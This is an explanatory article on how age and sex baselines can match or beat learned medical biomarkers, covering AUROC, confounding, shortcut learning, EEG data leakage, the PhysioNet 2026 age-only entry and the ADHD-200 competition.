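# When age predicts the diagnosis better than the model: demographic baselines for machine-learning biomarkers in medicine

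## Learned biomarkers, confounding and shortcuts

Entrants in the George B. Moody PhysioNet Challenge 2026 had to predict later cognitive impairment from overnight sleep recordings. Nejedly, Jurak and Plesinger reported in *The Age is a Strong Baseline* that the entry ranked first of 246 in the first phase divided each patient's age by 100 and did not use the recording.

The contest had asked for a learned biomarker, a score that a trained model computes from medical data and that is intended as a sign of disease or risk. With an older kind of biomarker, such as blood glucose for diabetes, doctors know what the substance does and why its level matters. To build a learned biomarker, developers give a model scans, recordings or images labeled by whether the person had the disease, and training finds whatever pattern separates the two groups. That pattern may come from the disease, but it may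 also come from the patients' age or sex, in which case the score repeats information the doctor already has.

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the electrical activity of the brain through electrodes on the scalp. Polysomnography is an overnight sleep study that records brain waves, heart rate, breathing, oxygen and movement. A foundation model is a large network that developers first train on a large amount of unlabelled data, often by hiding parts of the data for the network to fill in, and then adapt to particular tasks. *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (Lin, Wu and Jung, 2026) examined three EEG foundation models, including REVE, which was trained on about 60,000 hours of recordings from 25,000 people.

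### Training and testing

Each training example pairs an input with a label, usually a diagnosis. The labels in the sleep contest come from diagnosis codes in hospital records, according to PhysioNet's *Screening for Cognitive Impairment During Sleep Studies*. A model trained on them therefore learns to predict what a clinician recorded, which is close to, but not the same as, whether the patient has the disease.

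Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs agree with the labels. A flexible enough model can reach near-perfect agreement by memorising its examples, so developers hold back some patients and test the finished model on them. When patients are scarce, they use cross-validation. Five-fold cross-validation divides the patients into five groups, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats until every group has been the test set. Leave-one-subject-out cross-validation holds out one person at a time, and *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) describes it as the standard for EEG models meant to work on new people.

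All of this is internal validation, because the test patients come from the same population as the training patients. External validation uses patients from another place, period or setting. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, advise deciding what will be new when the model goes into use (a recording, a patient or a hospital) before choosing a split. They also warn that a validation result can be stable over many repetitions and still measure the wrong thing.

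### AUROC, pair by pair

Researchers usually summarize a learned biomarker's performance with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. As Hanley and McNeil (1982) explain in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, this is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. It equals the average over all possible pairs of one diseased and one disease-free person, where a pair counts as 1 if the diseased person scores higher, ½ if the scores are tied and 0 otherwise. An AUROC of 0.5 corresponds to chance and 1 to a perfect ranking.

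Suppose a study has three patients with dementia, aged 81, 74 and 66, and three controls, aged 70, 66 and 58. Each person's score is their age.

| | Control aged 70 | Control aged 66 | Control aged 58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient aged 81 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patient aged 74 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patient aged 66 | 0 | ½ | 1 |

The nine pairs add up to 7.5, which divided by 9 gives 0.83. Many papers would present that figure as a good result, but here it required no scan and no training. This is an age-only model, the simplest demographic baseline. A demographic baseline predicts the same diagnosis from simple patient facts such as age and sex, without the scan or recording.

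Dividing the ages by 100 would not change any entry in the table, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, make the same point with a model for ovarian cancer. If all its predicted probabilities were divided by 100, even a woman at extremely high risk would be advised against advanced surgery, but the AUROC would stay the same. So the winning formula in the sleep contest could rank patients well even if a 70-year-old's chance of cognitive impairment is not 70%.

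Six people are far too few for a reliable estimate. In Hanley and McNeil's example, one reader rated 109 CT images, 58 normal and 51 abnormal, on a five-point scale. The 2,958 pairs of normal and abnormal images gave an AUROC of 0.893 with a standard error of 0.032, so the second decimal is uncertain even with 109 images.

Plain accuracy, the share of people the model classifies correctly, is easier to understand but much easier to inflate. Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, give the example of a commercial program that looks for unsuspected clots in the lungs. It detects 94% of patients with a clot (its sensitivity) and correctly classifies 95% of those without one (its specificity). In a hospital where 3% of patients have a clot, its accuracy is 95%. But in every 1,000 patients, it flags about 28 of the 30 who have a clot and about 48 of the 970 who do not,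 so 63% of its alarms are false. A program that classified every patient as having no clot would have a higher accuracy, 97%. Its AUROC would be only 0.5, because every pair of patients would be tied, and its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, would be 50%.

Researchers disagree about how reliable AUROC is when disease is rare. Klontzas and colleagues think it can be misleadingly high and prefer measures based on the share of positive predictions that are correct. Van Calster and colleagues don't consider it misleading, though they accept that no AUROC value is enough to make a model useful. Van Calster and colleagues seem to be right, because AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients, and a disease being rare does not make that ranking worse. For learned biomarkers, the problem is instead that all these measures use only the model's final scores, so they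 cannot distinguish ranking by age from ranking by disease.

### Confounders and shortcuts

A confounder is a variable related to both the input data and the diagnosis. It can make the two look linked even when the disease has no effect on the data. Age is the obvious example, because brain waves change and the risk of dementia rises as people grow older. In a sample of mixed ages, the EEGs of people with dementia will therefore differ from the rest even if dementia itself does not affect the signal. Sex can also be a confounder. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) treat it as the confounder when a model has to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays.

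A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the study's data but is not the sign of disease that the model's developers say it detects. Many machine-learning papers use "shortcut" and "confounder" interchangeably. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recommends keeping "confounder" for its causal meaning, a common cause of two things that then appear related, and using "shortcut" for what a model relies on. Confounding comes from the patients and how researchers gathered them, so it exists before anyone trains a model. A model trained on those data may or may not use the shortcut that confounding makes available. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) argues that even finding a trait such as race in a model's internal features shows only that the model could have used it as a shortcut, not that it did so for the diagnosis.

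Shortcuts can also arise without a common cause. For example, everyone with Parkinson's disease in a study might take a drug for it that alters the EEG. The disease then affects the EEG through its treatment. A model could separate patients from controls by the drug's effect alone, and would then fail on the untreated people for whom an early test would be most valuable.

The term "shortcut learning" in deep networks goes back to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which used it for a set of failures that had gone by many names. One was the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was reading the questioner's face. Psychologists who study animals use the term "unintended cue learning", and the paper describes rats that appeared to distinguish colours in a maze but were smelling the paint.

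They illustrate the mechanism with a toy example, a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than chance when the positions changed, because it had learned position and ignored shape. Either feature was enough to label the training pictures correctly, so the training data gave no basis for preferring shape.

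One network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and could then make a reasonable guess at the diagnosis from that hospital's pneumonia rate. The token was a shortcut, and the hospital was the confounder that linked it to the diagnosis.

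Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on test data resembling the training data but fail on data that differ. Age doesn't fit this definition well, because dementia is more common in old people nearly everywhere, so a model that reads age from an EEG may still rank patients quite well at many hospitals. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* offers a definition that suits age better, based on whether a feature is relevant to the intended task, regardless of where the correlation came from. A correlation between age and diagnosis can exist in the population, as it does for dementia, or come from sampling, as when a study recruits its controls among students, and a dataset can contain both.

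Age and sex are legitimate evidence, and doctors use them constantly, so a model is not necessarily at fault for using them too. Brown, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, explain that shortcuts are hard to diagnose in medicine because such traits may be causally linked with the disease. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* takes a similar view of sex in the diagnosis of peripheral artery disease, and treats its use as a problem only when a classifier favours sex-related features over direct markers of the disease. This seems right, since a prediction that rests on age may still be a good one. But such a prediction cannot support the claim that the scan or recording revealed the disease. A demographic baseline tests that claim by showing how well age and sex predict the diagnosis on their own.

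### Data leakage is a different fault

Data leakage occurs when information that would be unavailable in real use gets into a model's development or evaluation, and it also produces impressive results that mean little. One form is using the whole dataset to choose the most predictive features before cross-validation. The form that matters most for medical recordings is including the same person in both the training and test data.

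EEG studies are prone to data leakage because researchers usually cut each recording into short windows to get more examples. Many studies then assign these windows at random to the training set or the test set, as Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024) describe in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*. For each test window, the training set then contains many windows from the same person, all with the same label. EEGs have stable personal features, so the model can succeed by recognising the person and repeating the label.

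Aggul (2026), in *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning*, measured the size of the effect in recordings of 121 children, 61 of them with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and 149 adults, 100 of them with Parkinson's disease. Aggul evaluated the same type of classifier on the same features twice, once with windows shuffled at random and once with each person's windows kept together. Keeping them together lowered balanced accuracy from 95.6% to 61.0% for ADHD and from 92.0% to 56.2% for Parkinson's. Plain accuracy for Parkinson's was then 68%, about the same as the 67% that would come from classifying all 149 adults as patients.

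Leakage does not always account for the whole result. In Parkinson's voice recordings, *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) found that leakage inflated AUROC by 0.11 to 0.20, but that an AUROC of roughly 0.69 to 0.78 remained without it. In a second dataset, a model estimated disease severity from recordings that patients sent in repeatedly. When tested on new patients, it did no better than guessing the average severity. Age had dominated its predictions. Exact age identifies patients fairly well when the same few people contribute many recordings, and the study takes age's dominance as a sign that the model had largely learned who each patient was.

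The solution is to split the data by person, so that all of one individual's data falls in either the training set or the test set. Adding more windows per person is no substitute because, as Baygin and colleagues point out, 600 EEG segments from 30 people still amount to 30 independent cases if the claim is about new people.

Splitting by person does not remove confounding, however. It removes the influence of quirks in one patient's EEG, because they don't help a model diagnose anyone else, but signs of age are shared across people. If the patients in a study are older than the controls, they are older in both the training and test sets, and a model that has learned to classify older-looking recordings as ill will apply that rule to new people. *bioLeak* (2026), which describes a software package for detecting leakage, treats subject overlap and confounding by laboratory or study site as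 separate problems. Lin and colleagues warn that even when no person appears in both sets, high accuracy may reflect stable personal traits that happen to correlate with the diagnosis in that sample.

The formula from the sleep contest, age divided by 100, is the limiting case because it has no adjustable numbers. It was never trained, so no information about test patients could have leaked into it. Its AUROC was 0.817 on PhysioNet's hidden recordings, which came from an institution that had supplied none of the training data.

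## How a model that detects no disease can look accurate

Dividing age by 100 worked in the sleep contest because the people who later received a diagnosis were generally older than those who did not. A model that is never given the patient's age can use the same difference if it can infer age from the scan or recording. It can then reach a respectable AUROC without detecting any disease.

### How age comes to predict the label

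Many diseases become more common with age, so a representative sample of patients will be older than a representative sample of everyone else. A few conditions are more common in younger people. In *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026) examined tissue slides from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. People aged 75 or over made up 12.5% of all breast cases there but 23.6% of a group with invasive cancer. Fibroadenoma, a benign lump, mostly affects the young. People aged 20 to 34 made up 10.2% of breast cases but 30.3% of the fibroadenoma group. A model that could estimate age from breast tissue would have an advantage in predicting both diagnoses.

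Recruitment can create or widen an age gap between patients and healthy controls. The CAP Sleep Database, a public collection of overnight recordings from a sleep centre in Parma, includes healthy controls aged 23 to 42 and patients with REM sleep behaviour disorder aged 58 to 82. People with this disorder lose the muscle paralysis that normally accompanies dreaming. Every patient is older than every control, so age alone separates these two groups with an AUROC of 1.

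Ifat, Mridul and Bhuiyan (2026), in *Patient-wise evaluation of sleep-disorder classifiers on the CAP Sleep Database*, trained a classifier to tell healthy controls from four groups of patients in this collection, using EEG, heart and chin-muscle signals from 94 people. Its balanced accuracy across all five groups was 0.572, against about 0.2 by chance. Age alone reached 0.504. Adding age to the recording features did not improve on 0.572, as would be expected if the features already contained most of the predictive information in age. The classifier most often mistook healthy controls (median age 31) for patients with a night-time form of epilepsy (median age 29). A model relying on age would make the same mistake, although the two groups may be hard to tell apart for other reasons.

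Researchers sometimes believe they have matched patients and controls by age when they have not. A Swedish team collected voice recordings to test whether they reveal chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which blocks airflow in the lungs, and reported a mean age of 72 for both patients and controls. Kafentzis and Arvaniti (2026), in *Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening*, concluded that the team had probably averaged over recordings instead of people. One 80-year-old control had contributed 306 of the 1,246 recordings. When Kafentzis and Arvaniti left that person out and counted everyone else once, the patients averaged 72.7 years and the controls 64.7.

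Age can predict the label even when it has no relation to the disease. If labels come from hospital records, as in the sleep contest, somebody has to examine the patient, make the diagnosis and enter the code. Older people see doctors more often, and a doctor is probably quicker to ask a 75-year-old about memory than a 55-year-old. Suppose a condition affects 10% of people at both ages, and a study includes 1,000 people of each age. If doctors record the condition in 60% of the affected 75-year-olds but only 20% of the affected 55-year-olds, the records contain 60 older and 20 younger cases. Age then predicts the recorded diagnosis with an AUROC of 0.63.

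Whether a model that relies on an age gap keeps working outside the study depends on where the gap came from. A gap caused by the disease itself will usually still exist in the clinic, but one caused by recruitment will not, and some X-ray models fail when the link between age and disease changes in this way. If the gap comes from doctors' coding habits, the model may keep its AUROC wherever doctors share those habits, because it is predicting them.

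### Age in tissue and in brain waves

Chen and colleagues' study of 1.3 million slides, from 257,322 patients and 25 organs, shows how widely age can be predicted from medical data. A foundation model for pathology converted small tiles of each slide into numbers, and a second network, trained separately for each organ, combined the tiles to predict the patient's sex or age group. The mean AUROC across organs was 0.828 for sex and 0.733 for age, where the age score was averaged over comparisons of each age group with all the others. Age predictions were most accurate for breast tissue, at 0.882, and barely better than chance for the pancreas, at 0.545.

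The age figures may be somewhat too high because some patients could appear in both the training and validation sets. Chen and colleagues split the data for age by case, since the same person can return at a different age. For sex, they kept all of a patient's slides in the same set.

Diagnosis seems to explain only a small part of the result. A model that recognises a fibroadenoma can predict that the patient is young, but when Chen and colleagues compared only cases with similar written diagnoses, the AUROC for age in breast tissue fell only from 0.882 to 0.874, and the average fall across organs was about 0.02. The rest of the signal may come from changes such as the shrinking of the breast's lobules with age. The study did not test whether diagnostic models use this signal.

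Few studies directly compare how well a recording predicts age with how well it predicts a medical complaint. Bott, Turgut and colleagues (2026) did so in *Exploring Electroencephalography for Chronic Pain Biomarkers*, using the resting EEGs of 623 people with chronic pain. They tried nine kinds of model in a total of 72 configurations to predict how much pain each person reported. They also had the same models predict age as a positive control, a task known to be possible that shows whether the method works.

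The best correlation between predicted and reported pain was 0.15, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The best correlation for age was 0.53, rising to 0.60 with raw ages instead of ages standardised within each dataset. A linear model using simple statistics of the signal at each electrode predicted age better than any of the deep networks. Everyone in the study had chronic pain, so the weak result applies to predicting pain intensity, not to distinguishing patients from healthy people by EEG. But if a team made that comparison with older patients and younger controls, its data would contain a strong age signal and perhaps very little other signal.

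EEG electrodes also pick up signals from the eyes, muscles and heart. In more than 2,600 recordings, Bomatter, Paillard and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning of brain-specific biomarkers from EEG*, found that these signals predict age and sex too, though much less well than brain signals do. Researchers who build brain-age models look for the age signal deliberately, but a model trained to diagnose can pick it up without anyone intending it.

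### A noisy copy of age

Suppose that the patients in a study average 72 years and the controls 64, with a standard deviation of 8 years in each group, and that ages in both groups follow a normal distribution. In a random pair of a patient and a control, the patient is on average 8 years older. The variances of two independent quantities add, so the standard deviation of the difference is √(8² + 8²) = 8√2, or about 11.3 years. The AUROC of age, which is the probability that this difference is above zero, is therefore

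Φ(8 / 8√2) = Φ(1/√2) = 0.76,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

Now take a model whose score is the patient's age plus a random error with a standard deviation of 6 years. The error averages zero and has nothing to do with age or disease. The mean scores are still 72 and 64, but the standard deviation within each group rises to √(8² + 6²) = 10. The model's AUROC is

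Φ(8 / 10√2) = Φ(0.8/√2) = 0.71.

This model does no better than chance at telling a patient from a control of the same age. It looks useful because the patient is older in 76% of all pairs. When the patient is eight years older than the control, ranking by age is always correct, and the model is correct 83% of the time. When the patient is four years younger, ranking by age is always wrong, and the model is correct 32% of the time. Pairs with an older patient are more common, so the model's errors lose more correct rankings than they gain, and it does worse than age overall.

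A significance test against chance would also fail to show that the model detects no disease. With 100 patients and 100 controls, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives an AUROC of 0.71 a standard error of about 0.036, so it is almost six standard errors above 0.5.

The same steps give the general form. Let d be the standardised age difference, the gap between the two groups' mean ages divided by σ, the standard deviation of age within each group. Let the score be S = a + bA + E, where A is age, a and b are constants with b > 0, and E is an independent error with standard deviation τ.

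- The mean scores of the two groups differ by b·d·σ.
- The standard deviation of the score within each group is √(b²σ² + τ²).
- The correlation of score with age within each group is r = bσ / √(b²σ² + τ²).

Dividing the difference in mean scores by the standard deviation of the score gives r·d. The difference between two random scores has a standard deviation √2 times as large, so

AUROC = Φ(r·d/√2).

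In the example, d is 1 and r is 0.8. The table gives the AUROC for other values, with age itself in the last column.

| Standardised age difference d | r = 0.4 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.8 | r = 1 (age itself) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| 1.5 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

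The AUROC depends only on the product of r and d. A poor estimate of age (r = 0.4) in a study with a very large age gap (d = 2) gives the same AUROC, 0.71, as a good estimate (r = 0.8) with half the gap (d = 1). The output of Bott and colleagues' best EEG model had a correlation of 0.53 with age. If the model kept that correlation in a study whose patients were one standard deviation older than the controls, it would reach an AUROC of 0.65 through age alone.

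*A Flexible Method for Diagnostic Accuracy with Biomarker Measurement Error* (Wang and Feng, 2023) and *Correcting AUC for Measurement Error* (Rosner, Tworoger and Qiu, 2015) trace this formula to work on laboratory tests, where measurement error pulls the AUROC of a good marker towards 0.5. Both papers use it to calculate the AUROC that the marker would have without error. In an example from Wang and Feng, a marker whose measurement error is as large as its natural variation has an AUROC of 0.75, which would rise to 0.83 with a perfect test. The same correction would raise the AUROC of the noisy copy of age from 0.71 to 0.76, which is the AUROC of age itself.

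### What the formula assumes

The derivation assumes that age is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, that the score changes linearly with age, and that the error has the same spread in patients and controls and is unrelated to age and disease. Some of these assumptions are easy to relax. For example, converting the score to a probability leaves the AUROC unchanged. If the spreads differ, Wang and Feng's formula divides the difference in means by the square root of the sum of the two variances. If ages are far from normally distributed, the result is only approximate.

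The COPD recordings are close to the worked example and show how well the approximation holds. With a standardised age difference of 0.726, the formula predicts an AUROC of 0.70 for age. Kafentzis and Arvaniti found that the patient was older in 752 of 1,110 patient-control pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.677. The controls' ages varied much more than the patients', and the three oldest people in the study were controls. Scoring each person by how close their age was to 78 gave a higher AUROC, 0.721. So a model that uses only age can beat a simple ranking by age if risk in the sample doesn't rise steadily with age.

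An AUROC slightly below that of age is a reason to suspect that a model is a noisy copy of age, but it does not prove it. A model that Kafentzis and Arvaniti trained on age alone reached an AUROC of 0.709, and one trained on 49 acoustic features reached 0.696. When they compared only patients and controls within two years of each other in age, the AUROC of age fell to 0.510, while that of the acoustic model was 0.717. The interval around the acoustic estimate was wide, from 0.552 to 0.859, because there were only about 24 pairs. The voices apparently carried some information besides age, though Kafentzis and Arvaniti could not rule out differences in recording conditions.

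A noisy copy's errors are also spread unevenly across ages. If doctors treat every score above 68 in the worked example as positive, the model detects 66% of patients and correctly clears 66% of controls. But it misses 91% of 60-year-old patients and gives a false alarm for 91% of healthy 76-year-olds. *Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation* (2026) describes a similar pattern in trained models, with more missed diagnoses among younger patients and more false alarms among older people, and attributes it to over-reliance on age. The pattern could instead arise because a disease is harder to see in younger patients. But if over-reliance on age is the cause, the test misses disease in younger patients, in whom doctors are least likely to suspect it without a test.

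### Why training favours age

Ordinary training does not favour patterns that track disease over patterns that track age. Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model assigned to the correct label. With equal numbers of patients and controls, a model that always assigns a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69. In the worked example, exact age would reduce the loss to about 0.58, and the noisy copy to about 0.62. Training strengthens any pattern that lowers the loss, and a pattern that tracks age lowers it from the start.

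Signs of age also have the advantage of being present in every recording. Ageing can affect a whole night of sleep or a whole slide of tissue, while a sign of disease may appear in only some patients, or for only a few minutes of the night.

How much a neural network relies on a feature depends on how easily it can extract the feature, as well as on how reliably the feature indicates the label. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls these properties availability and predictivity. In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape indicated the label with a set reliability. An image-recognition network relied too heavily on the larger shape, even when that shape's colour was the less reliable clue. In other experiments, linear models showed little bias towards more available features, and deeper networks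 showed more than shallow ones.

The COPD models also seem to have relied more on age than on any single voice feature. When Kafentzis and Arvaniti gave a model age along with the voice features, shuffling the ages between participants lowered its AUROC by 0.060, while shuffling the most useful voice feature lowered it by 0.028. The ranking of features varied a great deal between splits of the data, so the exact ratio means little.

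Learning an easy cue first can interfere with learning a harder one. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved this for a small two-layer network. The correct label depended on whether two inputs were the same or different, while a third input agreed with the label in nearly all examples. The network learned to use the third input first, exponentially fast. Once it classified most examples correctly that way, those examples contributed little to further training, and the network hardly learned the rule based on the first two inputs.

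The proof requires exceptions to the shortcut to become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows. Age is a much weaker shortcut. In the worked example, a cut-off at 68 years classifies only 69% of people correctly. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when a shortcut's strength is fixed, the network eventually learns the true rule but also keeps the shortcut. That outcome seems more likely for age and disease, at least with enough patients.

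A model can rely on a shortcut even when another feature predicts the label perfectly. This happened in the simulations of *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023), where a model trained with cross-entropy depended more on the shortcut than on the perfect feature. The model used the shortcut for the examples where it worked and memorised the rest. Its training loss was close to zero, so the problem could not be detected from the loss.

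Models are more likely to learn shortcuts when datasets are small. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the data, measured in bits. The total is the length of the model, which is fixed, plus the length of the labels once the model is known, which grows with every example. A complicated rule gives a shorter total than a simple one only when the number of examples exceeds its extra length divided by the bits it saves per example. If a sign of disease took 2,000 more bits to describe than a sign of age, and saved half a bit per patient, the model would favor it only in a study of more than 4,000 patients. These numbers are invented, but the COPD analysis had 67 participants and the sleep-disorder study 94.

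Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits in which colour was the shortcut. As the amount of data grew, networks moved from using colour to using shape, much as the theory predicted. Training on more patients may likewise help a model find a sign of disease, but it will not necessarily stop it from using age, because age still improves the prediction unless the sign of disease is perfect.

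## Stating the claim and choosing the baseline

When developers report that a learned biomarker has an AUROC of 0.71, they may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that the score predicts the diagnosis, meaning that patients in a new sample tend to score higher than controls. A stronger claim is that the score adds to what the clinician already knows. The strongest is that it measures the disease process, such as the loss of nerve cells in dementia. People can easily mistake the first claim for the third because the word "biomarker" suggests a measure of the disease itself.

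The first claim still holds if age alone has an AUROC as high as the model's or higher, because even a noisy estimate of age ranks patients above controls more often than chance.

Comparing the two AUROCs cannot show whether the second claim is true. In the earlier worked example, with patients averaging 72 years and controls 64, age has an AUROC of 0.76. Suppose two biomarkers also have an AUROC of 0.76. One is an exact copy of age, so adding it to age leaves the AUROC at 0.76. The other responds to a sign of disease that is unrelated to age within each group, and it separates the groups by one standard deviation, as age does. The standardised differences of two independent measures combine as √(1² + 1²) = √2, so the best combination of age and this biomarker has an AUROC of Φ(√2/√2) = Φ(1) = 0.84. To tell the two biomarkers apart, developers have to measure incremental value, which is what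 a biomarker adds to prediction beyond the demographic baseline and can be tested for significance.

The third claim loses its support, because the evidence that the model had found a sign of disease was its accuracy, and it could have been just as accurate by estimating age. The model may still detect the disease, or a kind of ageing that is part of the disease, but its developers need other evidence to show this. Predicting the diagnosis better than age does would not establish the third claim either, because the model might be using a different shortcut, such as the type of scanner.

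### Age as a legitimate predictor

Developers can object that age is a real risk factor, and that heart disease risk calculators include it without controversy. If a tool is meant to decide who should visit a memory clinic, it should use age when doing so improves the decision. This defence is sound for the first claim.

If age alone predicts dementia as well as a score from a sleep study, the score's accuracy should be attributed to age, which is free to obtain. A sleep study requires a bed, a technician and a night of the patient's time. Someone who proposes one as a test for dementia has to show what the recording adds to age. The accuracy of a score that includes age, whether as an explicit input or indirectly through the recording, does not show this.

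A doctor who doesn't know that a model's score contains age may also count the patient's age twice. Suppose that half the people at a clinic have the disease and that their ages follow the worked example. An age of 76 is then 2.7 times as common among patients with the disease as among the others, so a 76-year-old has a 73% chance of having it. Now suppose the doctor receives a score from a model that has only estimated the patient's age, and treats it as new evidence of the same strength. This multiplies the odds by 2.7 again, to about 7.4 to 1, and raises the apparent chance of disease to 88%.

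### The ADHD-200 competition

An international competition in 2011 gave an early example of personal data predicting a diagnosis as well as a brain scan. Eight research sites had pooled data from 973 children and young people, with and without ADHD. Each had a resting-state fMRI scan, which tracks changes in blood oxygen in the brain while the person lies quietly. The data also included a structural brain scan, age, sex, handedness and, for most participants, IQ scores. The organisers gave entrants the diagnoses of 776 participants. For the other 197, entrants had to predict whether each person had no ADHD, the inattentive type or the combined type, which adds hyperactivity.

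*ADHD-200 Global Competition* (Brown, Sidhu and colleagues, 2012) describes the University of Alberta's entry, a logistic classifier, which turns a weighted sum of its inputs into probabilities. It used site, age, sex, handedness and three IQ scores, but no imaging data. It had the highest accuracy of the 21 entries, 62.52%, and the most points. The best imaging entry, from Johns Hopkins University, reached 60.51% accuracy. Labelling everyone healthy would have been about 55% accurate.

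According to a note quoted in Yarkoni's *brain based prediction of adhd now with 100 fewer brains* (2011), the organisers considered the Alberta entry inconsistent with the purpose of the competition. Johns Hopkins became the official winner, and its team acknowledged in Simply Statistics' *Guest Post* (2011) that Alberta had scored more points.

The Alberta team tried many imaging methods and ran the personal data as a control, according to a comment by its project manager that Yarkoni (2011) reprints in *more on the ADHD-200 competition results*. In cross-validation on 668 participants with good scans, labelling everyone healthy gave 64.2% accuracy on the three-way diagnosis, the best of the team's initial imaging methods gave 64.7%, and the personal data gave 69.0%. Many of the imaging models classified their training participants perfectly but did no better than chance on new ones.

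A difference of two percentage points among 197 people is about four people, so the competition did not show that personal data predict the diagnosis better than fMRI. But it removed the support for the third claim. The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack pointed out at the time that any successful imaging entry might have been detecting correlates of age, sex or IQ rather than of ADHD.

The statisticians behind the Johns Hopkins entry replied that diagnosis is a demanding standard, and that a brain feature can fail it and still be biologically important. Brown and colleagues agreed, and illustrated this by simulating brain activity in two groups of 1,000 people. The difference between the group means was highly significant (p = 2 × 10⁻¹²), yet using it to assign individuals to groups was only 56% accurate. Their real scans also showed significant average differences between patients and controls,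 with heavy overlap between individuals. A disease can therefore have a real effect on the brain even when diagnostic accuracy is poor, but researchers need other evidence to show that effect.

Age was a weak predictor in the Alberta team's training data. Controls averaged 12.4 years and patients with the combined type 11.4, with standard deviations of a little over three years. If ages were normally distributed, ranking children from youngest to oldest would give an AUROC of about 0.59. Sex would have done better, at about 0.65, because 82% of these patients were boys, compared with 52% of controls. Using an age-only model as the baseline would therefore have made the scans look more informative than they were.

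### Which facts to include

A baseline should contain whatever the clinician knows before ordering the test and could plausibly use. Age and sex nearly always qualify. Education matters for dementia, because people with less schooling tend to do worse on the cognitive tests that doctors use to diagnose it. Body mass index matters for sleep apnoea, which is more common in heavier people. IQ, which was part of the "personal data" in the ADHD-200 competition, is a doubtful case because a psychologist has to spend time measuring it. The baseline should exclude results that doctors used to make the diagnosis, because they would partly reproduce the label.

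Site needs separate treatment. By the counts in *ADHD diagnosis from multiple data sources with batch effects* (Olivetti, Greiner and Avesani, 2012), 8% of ADHD-200 participants from Pittsburgh had ADHD, compared with 49% from the Kennedy Krieger Institute in Baltimore. Ranking participants by the proportion with ADHD at their site gives an AUROC of 0.63. Scanners and scanning procedures also differed between sites, so a model could recognise the site from the scan and reach the same AUROC. When Olivetti and colleagues corrected for site and for repeated scans of the same person, accuracy fell so far that they had to revise most of the conclusions of the standard analysis.

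No doctor would diagnose ADHD based on which hospital a child attended. The baseline for the second claim, that a scan adds to what a clinician knows, can therefore leave out site. The baseline for the third claim must include it, because site could explain the model's accuracy even if the model detected no sign of disease.

Including site can also make a baseline unstable. *Network, Anatomical, and Non-Imaging Measures for the Prediction of ADHD Diagnosis* (Bohland, Saperstein and colleagues, 2012) used 14 non-imaging features, including eight that identified the site and one that recorded whether IQ scores were missing. The 14 features together had an AUROC of 0.81 in cross-validation but only 0.72 on the separate test set. One likely reason is that the mix of patients and controls at each site had changed. Among the training participants with good scans, Pittsburgh contributed 66 controls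 and no patients, but in the test data, four of its nine participants with published diagnoses had ADHD.

When Bohland and colleagues added more than 12,000 imaging features to the baseline, the AUROC was 0.80 in cross-validation, which was no improvement, and 0.78 on the test set, a gain of 0.06. With 168 people, however, each test-set AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04. This is still better evidence for the scans than the competition ranking gave, and it comes from combining them with the baseline instead of only comparing the two.

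### Giving age its full strength

Researchers can unintentionally weaken a baseline by the way they enter age, such as by reducing it to two categories. In the worked example, recording only whether each person is over 68 lowers the AUROC of age from 0.76 to 0.69. A biomarker with an AUROC of 0.72 would beat this weaker baseline but not the original one.

Another is to assume that risk rises steadily with age. A logistic model with a curved age term avoids this assumption:

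log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁A + b₂A² + b₃S,

where p is the probability of disease, A is age and S is 1 for men and 0 for women. If b₂ is negative, risk rises to a peak at A = −b₁/(2b₂) and then falls. A steady rise would have been a poor assumption for the COPD voice recordings, where closeness to age 78 predicted the diagnosis better than age itself.

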